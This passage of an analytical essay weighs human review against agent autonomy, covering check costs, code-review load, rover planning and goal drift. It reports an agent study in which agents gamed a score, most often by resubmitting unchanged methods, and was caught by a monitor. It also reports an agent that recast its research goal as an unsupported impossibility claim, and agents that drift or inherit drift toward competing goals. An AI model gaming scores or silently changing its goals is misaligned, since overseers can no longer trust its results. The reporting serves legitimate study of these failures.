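
If each agent works alone for long enough, a person can use the time to serve others. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, call the number of robots that one person can operate effectively the *fan-out*:

$$\text{fan-out} = \frac{\text{unattended time} + \text{attention time}}{\text{attention time}}$$

Unattended time is how long a robot can work before its performance drops below an acceptable level. For a coding agent that stops at the end of a turn, it is roughly the length of the turn. With three minutes of attention per turn, the fan-out is $(0.75 + 3)/3 = 1.25$ for turns of 45 seconds and $(45 + 3)/3 = 16$ for turns of 45 minutes. One person could in theory keep sixteen agents busy with the 45-minute turns, but with the 45-second turns even a second agent would spend most of its time waiting.

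The people Long and colleagues interviewed usually ran three agents at once. Most ran two to four, and the most anyone had run in their ordinary set-up was eight, though one also described handing small, isolated problems to 20 agents in the cloud. If each turn takes 45 seconds, a person keeping three agents busy can spend only about 22 seconds on each result. To spend three minutes on each, she would need agents that work alone for six minutes. The interviewees therefore probably gave their agents longer jobs than the median, skimmed the results, or let some agents wait. One who ran five or six at a time was "pretty much always answering questions from the machine".

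Olsen and Goodrich give several reasons why a person can manage fewer robots than the formula predicts. A task may not have enough separate parts to occupy more robots, or the robots may get in each other's way, as two coding agents do when they edit the same file. The person also has to remember what each robot is doing, so each added robot increases the attention the others need. If attention rose from three minutes to five, the fan-out for 45-minute turns would drop from 16 to 10. In *Fan-Out Revisited*, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) propose a model of fan-out that gives more weight to the human side and report that it is more accurate than earlier models.

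A high fan-out also isn't worth much in itself. As Olsen and Goodrich point out, slowing a robot down lets its operator ignore it for longer. If agents took 90 minutes to do a 45-minute job, the fan-out would rise from 16 to 31, but each agent would finish about half as much work.

### What it costs to check forty results

The following example estimates the cost of these delays, using assumed figures for everything except the median turn length of 45 seconds. A task takes 40 turns of that length, or 30 minutes of machine time. Each re-decomposition takes three minutes of a person's time, which costs $4.50 at $90 an hour. Six of the 40 results require a change of plan. An agent that replans by itself adds ten seconds to each turn.

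| Who replans | Time if the person responds at once | Time if she notices each result after 20 minutes | Labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person, after every result | 150 minutes | 950 minutes (about 16 hours) | $180 |
| A person, after the six results that change the plan | 48 minutes | 168 minutes | $27 |
| The agent, after every turn | 37 minutes | 37 minutes | none |

A person who promptly checks only the six results finishes 11 minutes after the agent. If meetings or other work make her notice each result 20 minutes late, she takes two hours longer. Most of a person's lag behind the agent can therefore come from the wait before she looks, which a good alert could shorten without rushing her decisions.

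The labour costs in the table are probably too low. When she checks everything and responds immediately, her only breaks are 45 seconds long. She can hardly use them for other work, so the company pays for all 150 minutes, or $225. When she turns to other work, she needs time to get back into the task each time. If that took two minutes (another assumption), checking everything would cost another $120, and checking six results another $18.

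The second row also assumes that something picks out the right six results without her reading the other 34. A trigger that also flagged six others by mistake would bring the total to 66 minutes and $54. If results changed the plan about 37% of the time, as they seem to have in the biologists' laboratories, she would have 15 results to check, which would take 75 minutes and cost $67.50. She would have to look less often if independent steps were grouped into rounds.

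Whether a check is worth its price depends on what it prevents. With $\Delta p$ for the fall in the chance of a wrong turn and $L$ for the loss that a wrong turn would cause, a check pays when

$$\Delta p \times L > \$4.50$$

If a wrong turn would take an hour of her time to fix, worth $90, the check must reduce the chance of one by at least five percentage points to be worthwhile. If the loss would be $10,000, a reduction of 0.045 points is enough. This reduction is smaller than the chance that something is wrong, because she won't catch every error. If one turn in ten goes wrong and she would notice half of those, the check reduces the chance by five points, or by less if she sometimes replaces a good step with a bad one.

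Delay can add to the cost too. If each minute of delay costs the company 50 cents, a 20-minute wait and a three-minute check add $11.50, and the threshold rises to $16.

It's better to apply the rule to each kind of result than to the task as a whole. For example, a task might produce 40 results, and checking might help only for the six important ones. If each of those six checks lowers the chance of a $50 wrong turn by 50 percentage points, together they prevent an expected loss of $150. At $4.50 per check, checking the six costs $27, while checking all 40 costs $180, which is more than the loss it prevents.

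In the sales report, a person needs to check the step that overwrites the currency labels, but not the halving tests. Irreversible steps like the overwrite seem to be rare. Anthropic sampled nearly a million actions by agents that businesses had built on its models, and Claude judged only 0.8% to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At ten actions per turn, the 40 turns would contain about three irreversible actions, and a person could check them all for $13.50. This estimate is rough because the 0.8% comes from many kinds of agents, and Claude judged each action without seeing its full context.

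### When code arrives faster than people can review it

At one software company, output grew faster than the attention available to review it. In June 2025, the chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double their output, measured in merged pull requests, within a year. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues normally review before the company adopts it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests from 802 developers at the company between January 2024 and April 2026.

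The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3. He and colleagues credit AI with only part of this rise, and their main estimate is that it raised a developer's output by a factor of 1.46. In the company as a whole, the number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level while the number of reviewers grew to 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. Review changed as follows:

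| Share of pull requests with | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| an automated review by AI | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer wrote comments on about three pull requests a month throughout, but approved roughly twice as many without comment as before. In terms of the formula, the company mainly reduced $k$, the number of results that people examined closely, and didn't make close examination any faster. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of the pull requests that received written comments took at least 63 hours from the first saved change to the end of review. This figure peaked near 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026. The figure for all pull requests recovered in 2026 because many more of them received no written comments.

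The reduction in review had no obvious ill effects. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Many of the skipped reviews may have prevented too little to justify a reviewer's time. There may also be harm that hasn't surfaced yet, since these measures miss undiscovered defects, outages and code that becomes harder to maintain. He and colleagues conclude only that quality did not drop suddenly.

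The case is only indirect evidence about replanning. A reviewer mostly decides whether to accept finished work, and the developer can start something else in the meantime. When a person has to break a task into new steps, the next step can't start until she answers, so the same shortage of attention would probably slow the work more.

Spending on Claude Code also rose, from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, or roughly $19 per pull request. At $90 an hour, $19 would pay for about 13 minutes of a person's time, or four of the three-minute checks in the worked case. The worked case leaves out the price of model use, which is a significant omission for long turns. The company set no limit on spending for AI tools, so other firms may see less extra output and less strain on reviewers.

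Open-source projects show a similar but narrower decline. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined about 2,100 AI-related repositories on GitHub. People other than the author reviewed around 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, and this share held steady. The share was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for pull requests with signs of AI use, but the gap disappeared when the analysis was weighted by contributor rather than by pull request, so a few prolific contributors seem to account for it. Among "fleet operators", people who direct many agents, the reviewed share fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. Fan-out may help explain this, since one person's agents can easily produce more than other people have time to read.

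AI can also help with the reading. In a survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of developers had used AI to understand a pull request or guide their review, but only 13% had used it to decide which pull requests to review first. Using AI to prioritize might save more time and money. In the worked case, cutting each check from three minutes of attention to 90 seconds would mean that checking everything took 90 minutes and cost $90. Checking only the six important results at full length takes 48 minutes and costs $27.

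### A rover that waits for its planners

Even a slow machine can spend much of its time waiting for people. Operators of NASA's Curiosity Mars rover normally re-plan once per command cycle. They send instructions in the Martian morning, the rover carries them out, and satellites relay the results to Earth. Only results that arrive before the next planning shift can influence the next plan.

The planners mostly work daytime hours on Earth, which drift in and out of step with the Martian day, or *sol*. When they are out of step, the rover starts its sol before the team has planned a response to its latest results, so the team has to limit what it does that sol. If the rover drove somewhere new, for instance, nobody would know its surroundings well enough to plan the next sol's work. Gaines, Doran and colleagues (2017) report in *A Case Study of Productivity Challenges in Mars Science Laboratory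 Operations* that 41% of the mission's sols were restricted this way.

They went through three of the rover's campaigns sol by sol:

| | Pahrump Hills | Artist's Drive | Marias Pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sols in total | 19 | 24 | 24 |
| Sols that advanced the campaign | 8 | 13 | 14 |
| Little progress, for lack of data after a drive | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Unplanned extra drives | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| Postponed or nearly empty | 4 | 1 | 2 |
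| Further campaign work the rover had time and energy for | 72 hours | 62 hours | 69 hours |

Gaines and colleagues identify the reliance on people to choose targets and plan drives as perhaps the largest cause of lost productivity, followed by the need for people to respond when something went wrong. Most of $w$ comes from the timing of satellite passes and work shifts, and little comes from distance. At the average distance of 225 million kilometres, a signal takes about 12 minutes each way, which is too long to steer the rover live but far shorter than a sol.

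The team can plan two or three sols at once, but the rover's computer was in use for 12% less time per sol under two-sol plans than under one-sol plans, and 15% less under three-sol plans. The planners had too little time to prepare and check a full set of activities for every sol, and many activities had to wait until people had seen where a drive ended.

Hours of use are an incomplete measure of a campaign. Pahrump Hills had the smallest share of productive sols, yet the scientists and engineers generally found it the most satisfying of the three. They first drove the rover around the whole area to survey it, then used the results to choose targets for a second, closer pass. This gave them weeks or months to think between rounds, and a clear long-term plan to measure progress against. The three campaigns emphasised driving and taking pictures, so the numbers may not hold for drilling and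 sampling.

The obvious remedy is to let the rover decide more by itself. It already has to protect itself during a drive because nobody can intervene in time (Rankin, Maimone and colleagues, 2020). *Self-reliant rovers for increased mission productivity* (Gaines, Doran and colleagues, 2020) describes a prototype that goes further. Members of the Curiosity science team used it to explore an area on Earth in a simulated campaign, and it stayed highly productive with little operator contact. The newer Perseverance rover can adjust its activities on board using a system called Simple Planner, according to a 2025 talk at JPL, the NASA laboratory that operates both Mars rovers.

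AI has also begun to do some of the rover planning done on Earth. Human planners normally mark out a route as a series of waypoints no more than 100 metres apart. For two Perseverance drives in December 2025, Claude chose the waypoints instead, using orbital images and terrain slope data. The rover drove 210 metres on the first drive and 246 on the second, according to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026).

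In both drives, the model wrote a plan before the rover moved. Engineers then ran the commands through a virtual copy of the rover and checked over 500,000 variables before sending them. They had also collected years of driving data and experience for the model to use, according to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*. Planning with a model can shorten the time people spend deciding on and writing instructions, but the rover still waits for the next satellite pass and the next shift. JPL hopes such tools will reduce its operators' workload, but two demonstrations with this much preparation and checking can't show whether they do.

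### When the experiment is slower than the person

In some research, the experiment takes so long that a person's delay hardly matters. If a cell culture takes five days to grow, a biologist who gets to it 20 minutes late and spends three minutes checking it adds only 0.3% to the total time. If the culture is ready in the evening and she checks it 14 hours later, the delay adds about 12%. An agent that replanned in ten seconds could save her no more than that.

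Checks are also easier to justify here. An hour of the biologist's time costs $90. If an ill-chosen experiment wastes $1,000 in materials and staff time, spending that hour on a result is worthwhile when it lowers the chance of a bad choice by more than nine percentage points. The five days of lost time strengthen the case.

Running many slow experiments in parallel can make attention scarce again. If each culture needs five days of growth and an hour of attention, the fan-out formula gives 121 cultures for one biologist, but it assumes that she works around the clock. A laboratory with 100 cultures would get an average of 20 results a day, and handling them at an hour each would take two or three people working full time.

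## Who revises a plan better, a person or an agent?

Paying a person to read results makes sense only if that person then revises the plan better than the agent would. The decisions that matter come in the middle of a task. After the note on change 617, for example, the choice was whether to repair the code, inspect the records or call the manager. Most of the evidence about such decisions is indirect, and much of it comes from AI companies reporting on their own products.

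### How users steer coding agents

Anthropic found that Claude Code users make about 70% of planning decisions but only 20% of execution decisions. To get these figures, a model listed every meaningful decision in each transcript and credited each one to the user or to Claude. Planning decisions were choices about what to do, which approach to take and what would count as finished, while execution decisions were choices about files, code and commands. The shares don't measure whether the user or Claude would have decided better, and they combine first plans with later revisions.

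Sessions that ran into trouble are more relevant to this question, because somebody then has to change course. Anthropic counted a session as troubled if its transcript showed clear evidence of failure, such as errors, failed tests, repeated attempts or a frustrated user. Another classifier rated the user's expertise on a five-point scale, based on how precisely they gave directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and who tended to correct whom. The rating is specific to the task, so an accountant who has never written a program can count as an expert if she knows exactly which rules a script has to enforce. A session counted as a *verified success* if a model judged that the user got what they wanted and if the transcript contained hard evidence of it, such as passing tests.

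In troubled sessions, the rate of verified success rose from 4% for novices to 15% for experts, and the rate of at least partial success rose from 60% to about 80%. Novices gave up without any code in 19% of these sessions, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. These figures fit the idea that people who understand a problem are better at redirecting an agent.

These findings are still only correlations. Anthropic compared sessions with the same kind of work, estimated value, month, subject and broad type of occupation, but experts may also bring clearer tasks or tidier code. The expertise rating and the outcome also come from the same transcript. A user who catches Claude's mistake gets a higher rating partly because she caught it, and one who habitually runs tests leaves more of the evidence needed to verify a success. Even if expertise does cause success, the study only compares better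 human steering with worse, and has no matching sessions in which Claude re-planned alone.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that, over six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful agent tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The figure is self-reported, covers OpenAI's own researchers, and depends on an automated classifier and on estimates of how long a person would need. OpenAI concludes that agents still require significant steering, especially on complex tasks. That seems fair, but the count doesn't separate interventions that rescued a task from those that supplied a missing detail.

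Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) gives a self-reported figure that is more favourable to agents. Claude Code's success rate on the most open-ended tasks that Anthropic staff gave it reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Claude judged the sessions, counting one as a success only if the agent had clearly succeeded without needing corrections. The two companies' figures can both be right, since OpenAI sorted tasks by length and Anthropic by how open-ended they were. Staff may also have learned over those months which problems to hand over.

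### Two research projects without a human planner

The best evidence that agents revise plans badly comes from *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). The study took two research questions from papers that were not yet public and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other asked for a way to detect when a model that analyses tables receives data unlike the data it started with. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and a separate computing budget for experiments. It had to produce a paper good enough for a leading AI conference, which researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed.

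The agents did all the engineering without help, including hundreds of experiments, but the reviewers scored the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents' opening ideas were reasonable and resembled the authors' own early approaches. Things went wrong once results came in. Within fourteen hours, the agent working on tables had rejected all six approaches it considered, largely because of small or artificial tests. It had about 110 hours left but never tried a fundamentally different approach. Instead it argued that no such detector could exist and wrote a paper about the negative result, thereby revising the goal as well as the plan. One of the original authors called the step from a few failed signals to a general impossibility "a huge leap". The task may have encouraged this step, because the agent had to hand in a paper and had no option to report failure.

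The other agent planned to spend 36 to 48 hours on three methods. After a quick test of the first gave some positive results, it dropped the other two, and its exploration ended after five hours.

Both agents received warnings. Each could send its draft to a reviewing agent that saw only the finished paper, and in fifteen rounds this reviewer never recommended acceptance. Its criticisms overlapped heavily with those of the human experts. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They seem to have had more trouble deciding what to do about a problem than finding out about it. They handled smaller corrections well. The agent studying personas ran a test that overturned its own headline claim. Kirgis and colleagues also found that helper agents had reported five false or misleading results, all of which the main agents caught.

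Two projects are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the lead researchers are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at runaway speed, which could have influenced how they read the logs. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from another company, to repeat the project on tables and saw most of the same failures. That agent found a better dataset but spent its whole $3,000 in just over two days, mostly trying out ideas.

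The larger gap is that no person attempted either question in six days. The original researchers had worked on theirs for months. The rejections therefore show that agents re-planning alone fell short of a conference's standard, but a person re-planning for the same agent might have fallen short too. Judging from the logs, a supervisor could probably have helped most on the second day, when six approaches had been abandoned and most of the time and money was still unspent.

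### Agents with a score to improve

Agents look much stronger when something scores each attempt. METR summarises their progress as a *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Anthropic, the horizon was about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024, an hour and a half for Claude Sonnet 3.7 a year later, and twelve hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year after that. For Claude Mythos Preview it was at least 16 hours, which METR described as near the limit of what its current tasks can measure.

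Few twelve-hour tasks go exactly to plan, so an agent that finishes one has probably revised its plan competently several times. But the time horizon is the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, so it measures performance on whole tasks and doesn't isolate the revisions. Kwa and colleagues also scored METR's tasks for messiness and found them much less messy than real research, and agents did worse on the messier ones. An agent with a twelve-hour horizon on automatically scored tasks could therefore have a much shorter one on tasks where results change the goal.

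*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) compared agents with people at training small language models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deceiving users or agreeing with their mistaken beliefs. Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each behaviour for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour, received a score, read the other agents' results and chose its next method. The agents therefore replanned after every result while their goal stayed fixed. On two of the behaviours, they switched to a different family of training methods once it scored better.

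Twenty-eight researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety contributed 30 ideas for seven of the behaviours, spending up to eight hours on each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. On average, the agents overtook the researchers after 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, and the researchers received $150 an hour.

However, Chen and colleagues tested the people's ideas without letting them see the scores and try again. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so it overstates their performance. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores differed only by random noise, the top score would be about 2.6 standard deviations too high on average. Luck can't explain everything, since the top method for each of the ten behaviours also did better than the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. Chen and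 colleagues decline to treat the result as a direct comparison. Because only the agents could react to their results, it mostly shows how much an agent gains from reacting to 150 of them.

Another experiment compared 30 runs that started from a human idea with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups reached similar scores. Agents given a human idea had to try it first but could abandon it after a fair trial, so the experiment tests a person's initial idea but not their later revisions. The result suggests that the starting point matters little when attempts take few resources and feedback is quick.

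Some of the agents' revisions were meant only to raise the score. A monitoring program and a second check identified cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods. In 26 of those cases, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier result.

*When AI builds itself* describes an earlier Anthropic experiment in which both people and agents had time to develop their approach. The problem was how well a strong model can learn from a weaker model's supervision, scored by how much of the gap was closed between the weak model's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. Agents closed 97%, but they worked a combined 800 hours, far more than two people can work in a week, and used $18,000 of computing. People had also chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't carry over cleanly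 to production-scale models.

All of these wins depend on a score that measures the right thing. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much safety research involves work that is hard to check, so agents can produce convincing results with systematic errors that neither they nor people notice. In the sales report, an agent that tried 150 repairs and kept the best-scoring one could easily end up deleting the currency conversion.

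### The same moment, two next steps

Anthropic has also compared people and models at the same point in a task, which addresses the question more directly than any of its figures on whole sessions. It took sessions from early 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. For each session, it showed a model only the work up to a moment when the researcher took a detour, and asked what the model would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the researcher or the model had the better next step.

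Claude Opus 4.5 won 51% of the 129 comparisons, and Mythos Preview, a later model, won 64%. But Anthropic chose these moments because the person's decision could have been better. In the same test on 127 moments when the person had made a strong move, the models won only about 20% of the time.

A rough calculation shows how much the choice of moments matters. Suppose a share $q$ of all decisions resemble the detours and the rest resemble the strong moves. The model's overall share of wins is then

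$$0.64\,q + 0.20\,(1-q)$$

which reaches 50% only when $q$ is about 0.68. Researchers would have to take a detour at two decisions out of three before the model was the better planner overall. The true threshold may be lower, because the 20% covers several models and the best one may have done better than that. Many real decisions also fall somewhere between a detour and a strong move.

Hindsight distorts the judge's assessments in both sets. The judge had the outcomes of the researcher's choices, but nobody had carried out the model's suggestions. This favored the model where the researcher's detour had gone badly, and may have made its suggestions look worse than they were where the researcher's move had worked. The judge was also a version of Claude assessing Claude's suggestions. The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative than either figure alone, because both models were tested on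 the same moments.

The results would support asking a model for a second opinion, particularly when an investigation has stalled, but not letting it routinely overrule the person, because she can't tell in advance which of her decisions will be detours.

### When people change an agent's plan

Controlled studies with ordinary users show that a person can also make a good plan worse. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people completed six simulated everyday tasks with an assistant built on GPT-3.5-turbo. The assistant wrote a plan, then carried it out step by step. Some participants could edit the plan beforehand, some could correct the assistant's actions as it worked, some could do both, and some neither. The researchers rated the plans from 1 to 5. Ranges in the table cover the two groups that could edit the plan.

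| Task | Plan quality, no editing | Plan quality, with editing | Correct results, agent alone | Correct results, user corrects actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | 2.0 | 2.3–2.4 | 0% | 0% |
| Pay a credit card | 3.0 | 2.9 | 78% | 72% |
| Book a TV repair | 3.0 | 2.7–2.9 | 44% | 42% |
| Set an alarm | 5.0 | 4.3–4.8 | 95% | 89% |
| Book flights | 5.0 | 4.6–4.8 | 98% | 91% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | 5.0 | 4.6–4.7 | 6% | 23% |

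Editing helped only the currency plan. That plan had put two transactions into a single step, and the assistant carried out only one of them. Some users split the step, which raised the success rate from zero to between 10% and 13%. Editing worsened the flawed repair plan and all three plans that had been right from the start. For the alarm, correct results fell from 95% to 75% among people who could edit the plan but not correct the actions.

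Users made these edits before any results came in, so they were revising a first plan, not replanning. The last column is closer to a mid-task decision, and only the Japan trip shows a significant benefit there. The plan for that trip was sound, but the assistant often picked an itinerary that didn't match the request, and a user who saw the choice could correct it. Overall, 54% of tasks ended correctly with no human involvement and 56% when users could both edit the plan and make corrections, a difference that was not significant.

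Users had trouble telling when a plan needed revising. In the groups that couldn't edit plans, between 79% and 97% of users trusted each of the three flawed plans to produce a correct outcome. Users who miss such flaws would be as likely to approve a wrong repair as a right one.

GPT-3.5-turbo is a very old model, and the participants were online workers with no special knowledge of the tasks. A specialist working in her own field would probably edit better. But newer models also write better first plans, so a larger share of her edits would be to plans that were already right, and editing such plans did harm in the study. He et al. conclude that user involvement should depend on the task and the person.

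People had better results with agents that could talk to them throughout the work. *Collaborative Gym* (Shao, Samuel and colleagues, 2024) describes a shared workspace in which a person and an agent can both act and send messages at any time. Real users preferred the best collaborative agents' results to those of fully autonomous agents in 86% of comparisons for travel plans, 74% for data analysis and 66% for the section of a research paper that reviews earlier work.

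Tests in which GPT-4o played the user, with hidden information about what the user wanted, were less encouraging. When GPT-4o was also the agent, it delivered a travel plan within the step limit in 87.3% of tasks when working alone and 74.5% when collaborating. Its delivered plans scored higher with collaboration (0.641 versus 0.591), but if undelivered plans count as zero, the agent did slightly better alone (0.52 versus 0.48). In data analysis, collaboration lowered even the scores of delivered work, from 0.408 to 0.311 for GPT-4o and from 0.426 to 0.351 for GPT-4-turbo.

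Much of the benefit for real users may have come from information rather than better planning. A traveller knows which cities she likes, and an agent that can't ask her has to guess. People may also prefer a plan they helped to make. Shao and colleagues found communication failures in 65% of the sessions with real users and failures of situational awareness in 40%, so these agents often failed to use the help available. The models are old, as was the assistant in the previous study.

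### A fair comparison

None of these studies varies only who replans while keeping the model and tasks the same. The closest may be a comparison in the game Crafter, where a trained agent got further with people's plans than with its own, though nobody measured how reliably.

A fair test would use tasks in which each result affects the next step, such as tracing unfamiliar bugs. The same model would carry out every instruction. When the first surprising result arrived, the researchers would make two copies of the computer's entire state. A person would re-plan for the rest of the task in one copy, and a planning model would do the same in the other, both starting with the same history and background facts. Graders who didn't know which planner had produced which result would score the final results. Both plans would run to the end, so nobody would have to judge an untried suggestion with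 hindsight, as Anthropic's judge did. The researchers would also have to check that the model carried out each planner's instructions, since agents often depart from their plans.

Such a test seems feasible for small tasks. If one planner succeeded 50% of the time and the other 60%, a simple randomised comparison would need about 385 runs per planner for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With six revisions per run at three minutes each, the person would spend about 115 hours revising plans. Running both planners from copies of the same task should reduce the number of runs needed. Research projects are harder to test because a single run can take days and needs expert graders, and Kirgis and colleagues covered only two questions.

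A third group could be people who see the model's proposed revision before deciding. They might catch its worst mistakes and accept its better ideas, or they might approve whatever looks plausible, as most users did with the flawed plans. In some tasks, the current plan should already be right, so that needless changes lower a planner's score. Others should contain a mistaken goal, as in the sales report, and a planner should get credit if it stops and reports the mistake.

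## Who should decide when a result changes the goal?

When a planner reports that the goal is mistaken, somebody has to choose a new one, and that choice is harder to check than a new plan. A new plan can be judged against the existing goal. If the team uses bank statements because the invoices are locked in a warehouse, anybody can ask whether the new comparison still shows that the calculation is right.

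Changing the goal removes that standard. In the sales report, deleting the currency conversion and correcting the records would both make the test month match, so the old test can't show which the company should want. A new test, such as checking that every record agrees with its invoice, favours correcting the records only because somebody wrote it for that purpose.

Sometimes the purpose behind both goals helps an agent decide what to do. The manager presumably wants figures she can trust, which is a good reason to correct the records. But that purpose doesn't settle whether to reissue earlier reports, whether to delay this month's, or who should hear about the error first. Those answers depend on what the manager and her colleagues want and on who has the right to decide. Even if an agent guesses their wishes correctly, it may not have permission to act on them.

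### Goal-driven autonomy

Researchers in automated planning worked on this problem long before language models. *Goal-Driven Autonomy in a Navy Strategy Simulation* (Molineaux, Klenk and Aha, 2010) proposed a framework for agents that reason about their own goals, and tested it with the ARTUE system in a simulator for training naval officers. In one scenario, a ship is carrying cargo when a severe storm comes up and another vessel starts to sink. The agent has to put the delivery aside, find shelter and rescue people.

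Powell, Molineaux and Aha (2011), in *Active and Interactive Discovery of Goal Selection Knowledge*, set out the framework in detail. A planner receives a model of the world, the current state $s_c$ and a goal $g_c$. It returns a list of actions together with a list of expectations, $[x_c, \dots, x_{c+n}]$, which describe what should be true after each action. A controller then performs four tasks while the agent acts. In the sales report they would go as follows:

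1. *Detect a discrepancy.* The controller compares the new state with the expectation. The agent expected to find an arithmetic slip in change 617, but the note describes a deliberate conversion.
2. *Explain it.* The controller looks for a cause. Either the programmer converted the currency wrongly or the stored records carry the wrong currency. Forty invoices support the second explanation.
3. *Form a goal.* Given the explanation, the controller generates a goal that would resolve the discrepancy, here to correct the currency labels.
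4. *Choose among goals.* The new goal joins any others that are waiting, such as repairing the calculation, publishing on time and telling the accountants. The controller can add, change or delete goals, and it passes one of them to the planner.

An agent can detect and explain a result without deciding what anyone should want. Forming and choosing goals does require that decision, and ARTUE relied on expert-written rules for both. The rules specified which situations called for a particular goal and how important each goal was. ARTUE therefore resembles a branching plan for goals, because people make the decisions in advance and the agent has no good response to a situation the rules don't cover.

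Powell and colleagues built a version called T-ARTUE that could ask an expert for help when it was unsure. It described the situation, then either listed the kinds of goal it could pursue and let the expert pick one, or offered its own guesses for the expert to confirm or reject. After each trial, the expert could also point out wrong choices that the agent had made without asking. In the experiment, the experts were programs that had the right answers.

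T-ARTUE reached 90% of the performance of the hand-written rules after 5 trials in a submarine hunt and after 15 in the storm scenario. Over 30 storm trials, it asked roughly 11 questions, 90% of them in the first ten trials. In the submarine hunt, it asked roughly 27, spread more evenly.

The unrequested criticism mattered a great deal. If the expert noticed only some of the mistakes, the agent learned more slowly but ended up nearly as good. If the expert never criticised, the agent sometimes failed catastrophically because of a wrong assumption it had made early on. Its own questions never exposed the assumption, because an agent that asks only when it is unsure won't ask about a mistake it is confident in.

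McKenney and Ruml (2023), in *Goal-driven Autonomy Without GDA*, argue that an agent doesn't need a separate system for goals. A designer can assign a penalty to every bad event and let a planner minimise the total. In their simulation, a navy ship protects cargo ships from hidden submarines. The penalty is 1 for moving, 20 for a hit on a cargo ship and 80 for its destruction. The planner samples 30 guesses about where the submarines might be and picks the action with the lowest average penalty. Over 200 random maps, it did better than ships that followed fixed patrols or reacted to attacks, and it began to patrol without being programmed to.

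They didn't run ARTUE on these maps, so the experiment shows that a planner can manage without explicit goals, but not that it does better. Whoever set the costs had already decided that a cargo ship was worth twice as much as the navy ship, whose loss cost 40. For the sales report, somebody would have to assign costs to a late report, a false record and an embarrassing call to the accountants. If the manager has never weighed these against each other, an agent that minimises cost has to use numbers she didn't choose.

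### Agents that change goals by accident

An agent can also move away from its goal without anyone deciding that it should, which researchers call *goal drift*. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes this as a temporary subgoal coming to dominate the overall task, so that each action seems reasonable on its own but contributes little to the result.

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in their *Technical Report* on goal drift, measured it in a stock-trading simulation. A language model manages a fund with an explicit goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invests in. The simulation then supplies news and emails that favour a competing goal, such as profit, but never instructs the model to switch. The drift score is

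$$GD = \phi_b - \phi_e$$

where $\phi_b$ is the share of the available money that goes into shares matching the goal when there is no pressure, and $\phi_e$ is the share under test. If the model invests 80% correctly without pressure and 60% with it, the score is 0.2. A negative difference counts as zero.

One study tested four models from 2024, with 20 runs for each condition. With a plain statement of the goal, scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 when the goal was low emissions and from 0.51 to 0.93 when it was profit. Adding that this was the model's "one and only goal" removed most of the drift.

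The stronger wording helped less when the task itself required a change of direction. In this version, the model had to pursue profit first so that it could reduce emissions later, notice when the fund had grown large enough, and then switch back. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps of the temporary goal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong shares in 240 runs, even after 64 steps. Models were generally worse at selling the shares they had bought for the temporary goal than at buying the right ones afterwards.

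Arike and colleagues suspect the models were imitating their own earlier behaviour. When they replaced the temporary phase with meaningless text of the same length, most models drifted less, so distance from the original instruction wasn't the main cause. When they filled the phase with examples of the model answering in nonsense, drift rose with the number of examples. Most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant, and the researchers call the evidence suggestive.

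Newer models resist the pressure much better. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Inherited Goal Drift* with models up to GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Apart from GPT-4o mini, which they included for comparison, none drifted appreciably over 30 steps. But when the newer models took over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted, several of them continued in the wrong direction. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the trading experiments. Agents often inherit work from other agents, so this weakness could matter in practice.

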